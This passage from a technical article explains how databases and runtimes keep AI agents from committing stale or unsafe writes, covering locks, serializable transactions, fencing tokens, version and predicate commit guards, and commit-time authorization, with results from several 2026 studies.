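- Snapshot isolation: *W*₁ ∩ *W*₂ = ∅, so agent 1 commits.
- Optimistic validation: *R*₁ ∩ *W*₂ = {B}, so agent 1 has to start again.

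Berenson and colleagues also describe a case in which two transactions conflict without changing the same row. A set of job tasks may not exceed eight hours in total. Two transactions each find seven hours booked, and each adds a new one-hour task. Both commit, and the total is nine hours. Checking the versions of existing rows would not have caught the conflict, because each transaction only added a new row.

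The name of a database setting doesn't reliably indicate whether it prevents this. Ports and Grittner (2012), in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL*, report that users who asked PostgreSQL for "serializable" transactions before version 9.1 actually got snapshot isolation, and that Oracle users still did at the time. They add that the resulting errors typically corrupt data silently, and that people often discover the corruption much later. In current PostgreSQL, the Repeatable Read setting provides snapshot isolation.

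### Row locks

A lock makes the second agent wait before it decides. In PostgreSQL, adding `FOR UPDATE` to a query locks the rows it returns until the transaction ends:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT service, max_connections
FROM   pool_settings
WHERE  service IN ('A', 'B')
ORDER  BY service
FOR UPDATE;
-- the runtime checks that 300 + B is at most 500
UPDATE pool_settings SET max_connections = 300
WHERE  service = 'A';
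COMMIT;
```

If both agents do this under Read Committed, agent 2's query waits for agent 1 to commit and then returns A = 300 and B = 200. Agent 2 finds no room and doesn't change B. Each agent has to lock both rows, including the one it doesn't intend to change.

According to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, row locks block other writers and other locking reads but not ordinary reads, so dashboards and agents that read without locking can continue. Suppose agent 2 read both pools without locking and now sends a plain update that sets B to 300. Agent 1's locks only delay the update until agent 1 commits. The update then goes ahead, and the total is 600 again.

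PostgreSQL's *Data Consistency Checks at the Application Level* therefore advises updating a row that needs lasting protection, even if no value has to change. In the example, agent 1 could raise B's version number because its decision relied on B. A conditional update from agent 2 that expected the old version would then fail. A plain update under Read Committed would still succeed, so the protection also depends on agent 2 checking the version.

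Row locks also can't cover rows that don't exist yet. If somebody adds a service C with its own pool while agent 1 holds locks on A and B, the sum is wrong. The eight-hour example has the same problem. `LOCK TABLE` prevents this by locking the whole table, but it makes every other writer wait. Under snapshot isolation, the first query fixes the snapshot, so a transaction has to take the lock before that query. Otherwise, it holds a lock on current data while still reading old data.

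When two transactions each hold a lock the other needs, neither can proceed. PostgreSQL detects such a deadlock and aborts one of the transactions. Taking locks in a consistent order avoids most deadlocks, which is why the query above sorts by service. According to the manual, it is also a bad idea to keep a transaction open while waiting for a person's input. Waiting for a language model causes the same problem. For rules that don't correspond to particular rows, PostgreSQL offers advisory locks, whose meaning the application defines. The database doesn't enforce them, so they only constrain programs that try to acquire them.

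Another way to make the agents collide is to give them a record they both have to write. Ports and Grittner call this materialising the conflict. A one-row table could hold the total number of connections allocated so far, and each agent would have to claim its increase there, in the same transaction as the change to its pool:

```sql
UPDATE pool_budget SET allocated = allocated + 100
WHERE  allocated + 100 <= 500;
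```

The first agent raises the total from 400 to 500. The second agent's update waits, and when the database rechecks the update's condition against the new total, no rows match. The rule that spanned two records now involves only one, so a conditional update can enforce it.

A rule that the database enforces by itself is better still. Ports and Grittner point out that a database can enforce any constraint it can express, at any isolation level. With both pool sizes in one row, `CHECK (pool_a + pool_b <= 500)` would reject the second agent's change. It would also reject an over-limit change from an engineer who never added the two sizes, which optimistic validation lets through. However, someone has to foresee the rule and arrange the data to suit it, and this is practical for few of the things an agent relies on.

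### Serializable transactions

A serializable transaction needs no declared rule and no list of rows to lock, because the database finds the conflicts itself.

PostgreSQL does this by running transactions under snapshot isolation and checking for contradictions in their order. Agent 1 read B as 200, so in any serial order it must come before agent 2, which changed B. But agent 2 read A as 200, so it must also come before agent 1, which is impossible. Ports and Grittner call each of these ordering constraints a read-write antidependency. PostgreSQL records what each transaction read, and when a transaction has both an incoming and an outgoing antidependency, it aborts one of the transactions involved. Here one agent's change commits and the other's fails with error code 40001. When the runtime reruns the failed transaction, it reads the new pool size, and the sum no longer fits within the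 limit.

The records cover ranges of an index as well as existing rows, so the database would also catch the ninth hour in the task example. They don't make any transaction wait. The test is looser than Kung and Robinson's in that it allows a single antidependency, which is harmless. The database also aborts some transactions unnecessarily, because not every suspicious pattern is part of a real contradiction. In Ports and Grittner's tests, the failure rate stayed well under 1% and the overhead under 7% compared with snapshot isolation.

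The motivating case was the Wisconsin court system, which had hundreds of tables, more than 20 programmers writing queries, and software that generated more queries automatically. To rule out write skew by hand, someone would have had to check every transaction against every other. This analysis is even harder when an agent writes its own queries, because nobody has seen them in advance.

The protection holds only if every relevant transaction runs at this level, since a writer at a weaker level can break a rule without triggering an error. According to the PostgreSQL wiki, people who rely on this level commonly make it the default for the whole database. The protection doesn't extend to replicas, so an agent loses it by reading from a standby copy to reduce load on the main server.

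An agent that only reads data can still get a wrong result. In one of Ports and Grittner's examples, a shop tags each receipt with the current batch number. A sale reads the number, somebody closes the batch, and a report totals the closed batch before the sale has been recorded. The sale is then added to a batch whose total has already been reported. Without the report, the result would be consistent with the sale having happened before the batch closed, but the report's total rules out that order. PostgreSQL's guidance is therefore that applications should not rely on data read in a serializable transaction until that transaction has committed. A reviewing agent should likewise withhold its verdict until its transaction commits. Read-only transactions can avoid the problem by waiting for a safe snapshot before they start.

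For agents, though, the most important limit is that the database connects reads to writes only within one transaction. Suppose an agent reads both pools at 10:00 in one tool call and sets A to 300 at 10:20 in another, each as a separate transaction. At 10:10 the engineer raises B to 300. The total is now 600, and the history is still serializable because running the three transactions one at a time, in that order, gives the same result. The database cannot detect that the agent's write depended on its earlier read, so the runtime has to reread A and B and test their sum inside the writing transaction before it makes the change.

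### Reservations and fencing tokens

Testing the sum at the last moment is safe, but an agent may have spent an hour planning around capacity that somebody else has since taken. A reservation lets it claim the capacity first. In one short transaction, the runtime adds 100 to the allocated total and records a reservation for the agent. Other agents then see a full budget. When the agent is ready, the runtime spends the reservation in the same transaction as the change to A:

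```sql
UPDATE reservations SET state = 'used'
WHERE  id = 81 AND state = 'held';
```

The change can go ahead if the update affects one row. If it affects none, the reservation is no longer valid and the runtime has to roll back. A clean-up job can return abandoned capacity to the budget by changing "held" to "expired" under the same condition, and only one of the two updates can succeed. The reservation is single-use, so a repeated request can't use it again. It protects only the amount it sets aside, so if the agent also relied on A running a particular software version, somebody can still change that version.

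Fencing tokens deal with an agent that keeps working after another has taken over its lock, without detecting the change. Teams often coordinate work through a separate lock service, which grants each lock for a limited time so that a crashed program can't hold it forever. But a slow agent may still be working when its lock expires. For example, agent 1 gets the lock and stalls, the lock expires, and agent 2 gets it and makes a change. Agent 1 then resumes and sends its own write.

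To prevent that, the lock service issues a higher number each time it grants the lock. Agent 1 has 33 and agent 2 has 34. Each agent sends its number with every write, and the storage system records the highest it has accepted. Once it has accepted a write with 34, it rejects any write with 33. The comparison has to be part of the write, because a lock can expire just after a separate check. In the 2025 DynamoDB outage, comparing the plans' ages as part of each write would have kept the delayed process from applying its older plan.

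The storage system can't reject a token until it has seen a higher one. If agent 2 has received 34 and read data but not yet written anything, a late write with 33 still gets through and can make what agent 2 read out of date. Agent 2 can prevent this by registering its token with the storage system before it reads anything. Even then, the token shows only that agent 2 currently holds the lock. The facts agent 2 is working from may be out of date, for instance because a writer that doesn't use the lock changed them.

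### Complete batches and stale checks

A tool's "atomic batch" may guarantee only that either all the changes apply or none do, without isolating them from other people's changes. Suppose an agent submits a batch that raises A to 300, lengthens a timeout and adds an entry to the change log. If the engineer has raised B since the agent read it twenty minutes ago, the whole batch still applies and takes the total to 600.

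PostgreSQL transactions are all-or-nothing, but the default isolation level, Read Committed, isolates them only partly. Two queries in the same transaction can see different data, so an agent that sums credits in one query and debits in another may be comparing totals from different moments. Under Repeatable Read, both sums come from the same snapshot, but the PostgreSQL documentation notes that one might wonder "whether the answer is still relevant by the time it is delivered".

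Each of these operations also covers only the system that carries it out. The pool sizes may be in a configuration store, while the limit of 500 is a setting on the database server. If an administrator lowers the limit to 400 after the agent's check, no conditional write in the configuration store will detect the change. Two-phase commit, a protocol for committing in several systems together, can ensure that changes to both systems either all apply or all fail, but this all-or-nothing property doesn't enforce the limit. To enforce it, a team can keep the pool sizes and the limit in one store, or make every writer to either system take the same lock and have both systems check the lock's fencing token.

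| Operation | Guarantee | Race stopped | Race left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare-and-swap or conditional update | The tested value or version is current at the write | Overwriting a newer change to the same record | Changes to other records the decision relied on |
| `If-Match` | The same for one web resource, if the server supports it and writes atomically | Overwriting a newer version of the resource | Changes to other resources |
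| Row locks | Locked rows stay unchanged until the transaction ends | Conflicts between writers who all lock before reading | New rows, and writers who decided without a lock |
| Snapshot isolation | Reads come from one moment, and concurrent transactions can't both change a record | Lost updates | Write skew |
| Serializable transactions | The outcome matches some one-at-a-time order | Write skew, including through new rows | Reads from an earlier transaction or a replica, and writers at weaker levels |
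| Single-use reservation | The claimed amount stays claimed until used or expired | Two agents spending the same capacity | Changes to anything not reserved |
| Fencing token | The system refuses tokens lower than the highest it has accepted | Late writes from a replaced lock holder | Stale facts held by the current lock holder |
| All-or-nothing batch | Every change applies or none does | None (it protects against partial failure) | Any change since the check |
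| Any of these, within one system | Covers that system's data only | As above, within that system | A rule that spans two systems |

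## What the commit check should compare

A commit guard is a check that runs as part of the commit and can refuse the change. It can compare version numbers, but a record's version number rises with every change, including changes that don't matter to the agent. An agent can then lose twenty minutes of work because a colleague corrected a typo in a description field. The guard can instead test only the facts that somebody listed as relevant. Correcting the typo then doesn't block the commit, but the guard will miss any danger that isn't on the list.

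Zheng and colleagues illustrate the choice with an agent that is about to promote a data snapshot. The agent reads the snapshot's record at version 17. The snapshot has passed validation, policy allows the promotion, and nobody has promoted it yet. Promotion is safe as long as those facts hold and the data is intact. Before the agent commits, another writer makes one of three changes.

| Change before the commit | Global guard: has anything changed? | Version guard: has this record changed? | Predicate guard: do the safety conditions still hold? |
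|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation (version 18) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| An audit update changes a counter in the record (version 18) | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
| A monitoring note lands elsewhere (version still 17) | Refuses | Allows | Allows |

The global guard compares a counter that increases with writes anywhere in the system. The version guard compares the version of the record the agent read. The predicate guard evaluates predicates, which are explicit conditions that must hold for the change to be safe, such as "validation = passed". The failed validation and the audit update both move the record from version 17 to 18, so a check on the version alone can't distinguish them.

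All three guards fit into a conditional write. With the predicate guard, the promotion looks roughly like this in PostgreSQL:

```sql
UPDATE resources
SET    fields = fields || '{"promoted": true}',
       version = version + 1
WHERE  id = 'snapshot-12'
  AND  fields @> '{"validation": "PASSED", "promoted": false,
                   "policy": "ALLOWED", "integrity": "OK"}'
  AND  NOT fields @> '{"promoted": true}';
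```

Here `@>` means "contains" and `||` merges new values into the record. The last line keeps the agent from repeating an effect that is already in place. The version guard replaces the last two conditions with `version = 17`, and the global guard replaces them with a test of the counter. Kung and Robinson's validation resembles the version guard but covers everything the transaction read, so it would also make the agent start again after the audit update.

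### Sixteen operations with matched changes

Zheng and colleagues built a test system, ShiftGuard, around sixteen infrastructure operations, including restarting a failed job, promoting a snapshot, deleting an artifact that nothing refers to, and granting a role. Each operation has its own condition, such as "status = failed", and also requires that policy allows the action, that the data is intact, and that the effect isn't already in place.

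The system simulates five kinds of problem: a stale read, a write that isn't visible yet, a timeout after a write that committed, a partly completed operation, and a simultaneous change by someone else. Each kind has a harmful case, in which the change breaks a safety condition, and a matching harmless case, in which the conditions stay true. The harmless cases matter because a guard that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful cases alone.

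Three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B) produced 3,456 proposals, each with an action, a resource, the version the model expected to find and the model's stated confidence. The researchers saved these proposals and replayed each one unchanged under every guard, so any difference in outcome comes from the guard and not from a model choosing differently between runs. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, supplied another 1,152 proposals as a replication.

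The models' confidence was no use as a safety check. It fell in the top tenth of the scale for 87% of proposals, and it separated safe proposals from unsafe ones about as well as chance. Models with around 30 billion parameters did no better. This is unsurprising, because a model's confidence can't reflect a change the model hasn't seen.

In the PostgreSQL test, a second writer made its change between the check and the use. The proposals were scripted, with the right action and version, so that model errors wouldn't affect the comparison. Running sixteen operations in eleven cases (five pairs and one with no change), twenty times each, gave 3,520 trials per guard. A separate program then judged the writes that reached the database.

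| Method | Unsafe writes, all trials | Harmless changes that led to a refusal | Safe completions, all trials | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Separate preflight check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Global guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Version guard (version held by the runtime) | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
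| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.68 ms |
| Row lock | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |

The 45.5% is the share of trials that contained a harmful change (1,600 of 3,520), because neither the direct write nor the preflight check stopped any of them. The 80% also reflects how the researchers built the test. Of the 1,600 harmless changes, 1,280 touched the agent's record and 320 touched only monitoring data. The version guard refused to commit after all 1,280 and after none of the 320. On a real system, the guard's rate of needless refusals would depend on how often people make harmless edits to the same records.

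The count of safe completions includes any valid final state, even one the other writer produced, so a refused write can count as a success. The row lock scores highest because it made the other writer wait, so the harmful change arrived after the agent had finished and the agent's action was safe when it happened.

The serializable transaction and the row lock let harmless changes through because they also tested the safety conditions, in application code inside the transaction. The serializable transaction had to retry in every trial where the record changed, which explains most of its extra latency. But these delays are small compared with the seconds that model inference takes, so speed is a poor reason to prefer one guard to another.

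In a second set of runs, writers made changes at random times while four agents each paused for a fixed interval before writing. With sixteen writers and a pause of 0.3 seconds, the version guard's needless refusals rose from about 5% to 46% of all attempts as the harmless share of changes rose from 10% to 70%. At 70%, the predicate guard safely completed 77.8% of attempts, the version guard 33.5% and the global guard 3.5%. Even with a single writer and a pause of 0.05 seconds, the global guard refused more than 90% of attempts, although almost no changes affected the agent's record. Its counter also rose when the test created unrelated records.

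*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) found a difference in the same direction with a simulated purchasing system. When the evidence or policy behind 20% of transactions changed, a gate that required every input to be unchanged committed 80.1% of all transactions, while one that retested each purchase against current facts committed 92.8%. One of the paper's test cases contains an arithmetic error, so its measurements deserve less weight than the PostgreSQL results.

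### Why a preflight check looks safe under random timing

The preflight check let through every harmful change that the researchers forced into the gap between the check and the commit. In the randomly timed runs, however, it allowed at most one unsafe write in 400 attempts. Direct writing was unsafe in up to 66% of attempts.

The preflight check leaves a much shorter window for conflicting changes than a direct write does. A direct write relies on what the agent read before its 0.3-second pause, so any change during the pause can invalidate it. The preflight check reads the record again after the pause and then writes, which together usually took less than half a millisecond.

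If changes arrive at random at a rate of *r* per second, the chance that at least one lands in a window of *w* seconds is *P* = 1 − e^(−*rw*). In the busiest direct-write runs, the record changed during 74% of attempts. With a window of 0.3 seconds, that implies about 4.5 changes per second. At the same rate, a window of half a millisecond has about a 0.2% chance of a change, or about one in 440 attempts, so a test of 400 attempts will often show no failures.

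The preflight check did well mainly because the database ran locally and answered very quickly. If the check involved a remote service and took 200 milliseconds, the chance of a change in the window would be 59% at 4.5 changes per second. Zheng and colleagues also tried asking a separate authorization service and then writing without the policy condition. At most 0.5% of writes were unsafe when changes were randomly timed, but this rose to 9.1% when the change was forced into the gap. Those unsafe writes were all the trials in which policy stopped allowing the action.

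### Who holds the version number

A version guard needs the version number the agent read. Either the model can copy that number into its proposal, or the runtime can record it when it serves the read and attach it to the write. In the replay of the frozen proposals, versions copied by the model led to unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, while versions recorded by the runtime led to none.

The guard can fail when a model is shown version 17 but writes 18. If the record hasn't changed, the guard rejects the promotion, and the only consequence is a retry. But if a failed validation has just moved the record to version 18, the wrong number matches and the promotion goes through.

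How often this happened depended on the model. Phi-4-mini gave a version number other than the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions ended in an unsafe write. Llama-3.2-3B made the same mistake in 36.5% of its proposals, and its unsafe write rate was 14.8%, rising to 31.7% when the researchers collected new proposals on different hardware. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number correctly, and their unsafe write rates were at or below 1.1%. A stronger model would probably copy the number correctly nearly every time, but there is little reason to rely on that when ordinary software can store it.

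The runtime has to use the version from the read that informed the model's decision, because a version fetched just before the write would almost always match.

### Hazards outside the declared conditions

The predicate guard's perfect score covers only the conditions that the researchers had declared. They also tested five hazards that those conditions left out, running each one twenty times, and the guard let them through every time.

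| Operation | What happened after the agent's read | Where the change was | Global and version guards | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote a snapshot | Somebody promoted a newer one | Same record | Refuse | Allows |
| Grant a role | The approval expired | Same record | Refuse | Allows |
| Rotate a credential | Another rotation started | Same record | Refuse | Allows |
| Delete an unused artifact | A new job began to refer to it | Another table | Allow | Allows |
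| Add workers to a job | The worker quota ran out | Another table | Allow | Allows |

The best argument for version checks is that nobody has to foresee that a second credential rotation might be dangerous. The rotation changes the record, which raises the version, so the agent has to look again. But the guard only detects changes that raise the number it compares. Even the global guard did not detect the new reference or the exhausted quota, because the test system's counter didn't cover those tables.

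He and Yu prove that some trade of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a guard can't distinguish between two situations, and the write is safe in one and unsafe in the other. If the guard commits in the safe situation, it will also commit in the unsafe one, so it can avoid unsafe commits only by refusing both. A guard that doesn't read the quota table is in this position whenever an agent requests more workers, and no better test of the job's own record will help.

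Zheng and colleagues tried to fix the deletion hazard by adding the missing condition, so that the agent deletes the artifact only if the reference table has no entry for it. In 100 trials for each kind of timing, the condition stopped every deletion when the new reference had already been committed, but none when the reference was still being written as the deletion began.

The condition failed for the same reason as the single-statement check on the two connection pools. The deletion waited for the job's lock on the artifact's record, but it still read the reference table as it stood when the deletion began. The repair that worked takes the lock in one statement and makes the check in the next:

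```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT id FROM resources WHERE id = 'artifact-9' FOR UPDATE;
UPDATE resources
SET    fields = fields || '{"deleted": true}'
WHERE  id = 'artifact-9'
  AND  fields @> '{"deleted": false, "policy": "ALLOWED"}'
  AND  NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM artifact_references
                   WHERE artifact = 'artifact-9');
COMMIT;
```

(This version leaves out some of the declared conditions for brevity.) The second statement starts after the wait and gets a new view of the data, so it finds the reference. With this version, no unsafe deletion got through under either timing. The median deletion time rose from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The repair also works only if every job that adds a reference takes the same lock first.

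*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes MasuGate, a runtime that makes such dependencies part of the condition. In the paper's example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits, and two agents each transfer one credit from different accounts. The team ends up having spent 11, which is another case of write skew. In MasuGate, a rule can read the budget only through a registered function that declares what it depends on. Because the transfer also declares that it changes the budget, the runtime can lock the budget while it evaluates the rule and makes the transfer.

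In a heavier test with room for 50 transfers, MasuGate allowed exactly 50 of 256 requests. The policy engine Cedar, using a spending total supplied by the caller, allowed about 81. Cedar evaluated the rule correctly each time, but other transfers had made its figures out of date. MasuGate's guarantee doesn't cover a dependency that the function's author forgets to declare.

### Writing and testing the conditions

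Writing conditions by hand for hundreds of tools is slow, so several groups have tried using language models to write them. The results suggest that omissions are common and easy to miss. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model that wrote access rules in a single pass left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that needed one and the status condition in 44%. Running fixed checks on the generated rules eliminated these omissions on the test set.

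In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn customer-service policies into rules for tool calls. Automatic checks found structural defects in 37% of the raw rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer. The instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool, including the authentication tools, until the user was authenticated. With the repaired rules, the share of an agent's state-changing calls that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer.

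A missing condition goes unnoticed until the case it should have covered comes up, whereas a rule that blocks everything shows up the first time somebody uses it. Babu and Iyer (2026) report in *Contract2Tool* that their best models recovered essentially all the preconditions of 100 synthetic tools from documentation and execution logs. But they warn that a real tool may have preconditions that never appear in its logs, and they recommend human review for risky actions. For instance, logs of successful deletions may contain no case where a new reference should have prevented the deletion.

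*ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends tests that cover every rule, scenarios written by independent authors, and mutation tests, which deliberately break a rule to see whether the tests then fail. Zheng and colleagues did something similar by removing conditions one at a time. Every harmful policy change got through when they removed the policy condition, but nothing harmful got through when they removed the integrity condition, because the check for an effect already in place stopped the same cases. When they removed both the integrity condition and that check, a quarter of the harmful partly completed operations got through. Removing one condition at a time can therefore make a necessary condition look redundant.

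Tests should also check for needless refusals. Yu and colleagues applied their rules to recordings of an agent that had worked without them. In one trial domain, a rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in runs where the agent had completed its task correctly.

The check needs a separate rule for missing data. Suppose a rule allows an action only if the account is not frozen, but the record has no "frozen" field because an import failed. A simple test for "frozen = true" finds no match and allows the action. *LEANGUARD* (2026) avoids this by treating missing or malformed data as an error rather than a false condition. It allows an action only if every relevant part of the rule evaluates without an error.

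### What agents do after a refusal

A refused agent usually tries again, and the wording of the refusal affects what it tries. Zheng and colleagues tested four refusal notices on models in 1,839 cases where a harmful change had led to a refusal and repeating the action would be unsafe. They counted how often the models tried to commit anyway.

| Notice to the model | Unsafe retry attempts |
|---|---|
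| The version changed, with a reading from a replica | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the actual current state | 26.6% |
| A precondition failed, with the actual current state | 5.2% |
| The particular condition that failed, with its current value | 1.6% |

A replica can lag behind the main database, so the model might still see outdated data after the first notice. Supplying the current state nearly halved the unsafe retries. Describing the problem as a failed precondition made a larger difference. The last step, naming the condition, reduced unsafe retries by 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference.

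When the notice mentioned only a version change, Llama-3.2-3B retried in 86.7% of cases even though it was shown the current state, while Qwen3-4B retried in 1.2%. These were attempts, not unsafe writes, because the guard was still in place to refuse them. Because retrying would have been harmful in every case, the experiment can't show whether a strongly worded refusal also discourages agents from retrying when it would be safe.

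A predicate guard's refusal is more informative than a version guard's, because it means that a safety condition has failed, not just that the record changed. Even with a predicate guard, a conditional update that changes no rows doesn't identify which condition failed, so the runtime has to read the record again to find out.

### ATR and the 80-pound refund

The three guards can only return yes or no. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from CoAgent's, proposes ATR, a system with four outcomes. In its example, an agent that handles refunds reads that an £80 order has arrived, that the item is defective and that nobody has refunded it. The agent is allowed to approve refunds of up to £100. It proposes an £80 refund, and something changes while it waits for approval.

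| Change while the agent waits | Effect on the decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The refund limit falls to £90 | 80 ≤ 90, so the refund is still allowed | Keep |
| The customer's display name changes | None, but the name needs updating | Refresh |
| Somebody corrects the record to show no defect | The reason for the refund has gone | Replan |
| The refund limit falls to £50 | The agent lacks the authority | Block |
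| Another worker issues the refund | A second refund would be a duplicate | Block |

Each of these changes would fail a version check. In ATR, a new version only triggers a closer check. When the agent decides, ATR records the evidence the agent read and the premises that justify the action. A premise is a condition that a small program, called a validator, can retest. The refund has five premises: the order has arrived, the item is defective, nobody has issued a refund, the amount is within the limit, and the agent is authorized to issue one. The model's written reasoning doesn't count as a premise, because software can't reliably retest it.

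ATR also keeps an index from each piece of evidence to the premises that depend on it. If the limit changes, it can retest only the premise about the limit, not the other four. If several outcomes apply, ATR uses the most severe. "Replan" means the task may still be possible another way. "Block" is for failures of safety, authority or policy, for actions that nobody can undo, and for cases where ATR can't verify one of those conditions.

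Retesting the premises would still leave a gap before the refund itself, so ATR passes the version tokens of the evidence to the system that carries out the action. That system has to refuse if a token no longer matches, and ATR then tests the premises again. Lyu and colleagues give a safety proposition for this arrangement, which rests on five assumptions:

1. Every piece of evidence that could affect the action has a recorded link to it.
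2. Each validator gives the right answer for its premise.
3. Any change that could alter a premise also changes the token of its evidence.
4. The token sent with the action comes from the same reading that the validator tested.
5. The target system applies the action only while every token still matches, with no gap between the comparison and the action.

If all five assumptions hold, an action can't commit through ATR when a blocking premise is false and the tokens cover the evidence for that premise. If the premise is already false when ATR tests it, the first two assumptions guarantee that ATR detects this and blocks the action. If the premise becomes false afterwards, the third and fourth guarantee that the token sent with the action is out of date, and the fifth guarantees that the target system refuses the action.

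Lyu and colleagues also tested what happens when an assumption fails. They randomly removed the recorded link to the one piece of evidence that mattered. With 1%, 5% and 10% of links missing, ATR wrongly allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of unsafe actions, so nearly every missing link led to an unsafe action. In another test, the refund policy was outside the order record and changed after ATR's check. The target system issued the refund in all 100 runs when it compared only the order's version, but refused in all 100 when it also compared the policy's token.

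The paper's main result is that ATR gave the right outcome in all 210,000 runs. Those runs repeat only 15 cases (five changes in each of three scenarios). Developers wrote the conditions by hand, and the same business rules supplied the expected answers. No language model took part. The result shows that the program applies its rules correctly, but not how often people or models would write the right premises for a real task.

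With 4,093 recorded reads, ATR took 9.3 microseconds to check a change using its index, while a version that scanned everything took 2,596 microseconds. Even the slower check took under three milliseconds, so selective checking seems more useful where testing a premise means calling a remote service or asking a person. The timings did not include such calls.

### Choosing between versions and conditions

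A rough calculation helps to compare the two approaches. Suppose a change has landed in the gap. Let *h* be the chance that it is harmless, and *m* the chance that a harmful change escapes the predicate guard because nobody listed the condition. Let *C*_r be the cost of a needless refusal and *C*_u the cost of an unsafe write. If the version guard catches every harmful change, its expected cost is *hC*_r. The predicate guard's expected cost is (1 − *h*)*mC*_u. The predicate guard is therefore cheaper when

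*C*_u / *C*_r < *h* / ((1 − *h*)*m*).

If 90% of changes are harmless and the conditions miss 2% of harmful ones, the right-hand side is 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.02) = 450. The predicate guard is then the better choice unless an unsafe write is more than 450 times as bad as making the agent start again. Restarting a job twice is probably below that threshold, and deleting the only copy of a dataset is well above it. The least reliable number is *m*, the share of harmful changes that the conditions miss, which no study has measured for a real system. It includes dangers that nobody has thought of, so a team can't estimate it well by inspecting its own rules.

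Refusals also vary in how much they disrupt work. If an agent needs an hour to prepare a change and somebody edits the record every ten minutes, a version guard may keep the agent from ever finishing. For a record that changes once a month, the same guard causes almost no disruption and needs no list of conditions.

Passing the conditions also shows less than an unchanged version does, because it means only that the action is still permitted, not that the agent would still choose it. Suppose an agent picks the cheaper of two suppliers and the other then undercuts it. The order is still within budget and the supplier is still approved, so every safety condition holds, but the reason for the choice is gone. He and Yu treat these as separate guarantees, one that everything the agent relied on is unchanged and the other only that the action is acceptable now. If the choice itself matters, the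 conditions have to include the comparison behind it.

A runtime can combine the two approaches by letting the action continue after a version change only if the conditions hold *and* every changed field is on a list of fields known to be harmless. The audit counter would be on that list, so the audit update wouldn't stop the promotion. A new field recording that somebody had promoted a newer snapshot wouldn't be, so the agent would have to look again. ATR has a similarly cautious default, replanning or blocking when evidence changes and has no precise validator. If somebody forgets to list a harmless field, the agent loses some time, whereas a forgotten safety condition can let an unsafe write through. Of the five undeclared hazards, the combined rule would catch the three that changed the agent's own record. It would miss the new reference and the exhausted quota because they change other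 tables, so the guard has to read those tables under a lock that their writers also take.

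## Approvals that no longer cover the change

A change can be unsafe to commit even if both it and the system it applies to are the same as when they were checked. Suppose an agent has prepared a deployment and a release manager has approved it. Before the agent sends the request, the manager learns of a problem and withdraws the approval. The artifact, target and settings are still the same, so a version guard detects no difference and lets the deployment through. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) starts from this case. The approval and the artifact often belong to different services, and a check on one can't detect a change in the other.

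An approval can also be current but cover a different change from the one requested, which Santos-Grueiro calls an effect-binding mismatch. For example, an agent may have approval to change ticket 42 but request a change to ticket 99, which nobody approved. The approval for ticket 42 is still current because nobody has withdrawn it and neither ticket has changed.

The withdrawn approval is a check-use gap because the deployment was authorized at one moment and not the next. A script that someone edits after a reviewer approves it is another. An atomic check at the commit closes such gaps. The request for ticket 99 is instead a scope mismatch, because the approval never covered that request. An atomic check helps there only if it also compares the request with what the approver agreed to.

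### Five parts of a valid justification

Santos-Grueiro's rule, commit-time authorization, covers both failures. A change may commit only if at least one complete justification for it is valid when it commits. A justification has up to five parts.

| Part | Condition at the commit | Example | Usual source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The permission is live and names this exact effect | The manager's approval of this deployment | Approval service |
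| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The ticket is still at the version the approver saw | Owner of the resource |
| Dependencies | Any work that had to finish first has finished | A second agent has completed its review | Orchestrator (the software that coordinates the agents) |
| Binding | The request matches the approved effect | Same target, operation and content | Runtime or owner of the resource |
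| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the route that led here | The branch of work that proposed the change is still active | Orchestrator |

Every policy requires a grant and a binding, and can require the other three parts where they matter. The agent can't vouch for any of the five. It carries only an identifier for each justification, and trusted software collects signed claims from the services responsible for those facts.

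An exact effect consists of an identifier, a target, an operation and a digest of the content. A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from data, and in practice any edit to the data produces a different one. For a justification *J*, the full test is

Valid(*J*) = Shape ∧ Trusted ∧ Coherent ∧ Live ∧ Current ∧ Ready ∧ Bound ∧ Eligible.

The last five terms match the rows of the table, in order. "Shape" means that every required part is present exactly once. "Trusted" means that each claim comes from a service allowed to make it. "Coherent" means that all the claims belong to the same justification.

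The change can commit if any one justification passes. If one manager withdraws approval but another has independently approved the same deployment, it can still go ahead.

### Two approvals for one ticket

Santos-Grueiro's ticket example shows most clearly why coherence is needed. Suppose the proposed change is to close ticket 42, and an approver gives approval 3 while the ticket is at version 7. The customer then adds a comment, which moves the ticket to version 8. Somebody gives approval 4 for version 8, then reads the comment properly and revokes approval 4, but nobody has revoked approval 3.

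| | Is the approval live? | Was it given at the current version, 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, at version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, revoked | Yes |
| Each fact checked separately | Yes, from approval 3 | Yes, from approval 4 |

Neither approval authorizes closing the ticket now. Software that checks each fact separately still closes it, because it finds a live approval and an approval for the current version. Both facts are true and up to date, but no single approval is both live and for the current version. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling.

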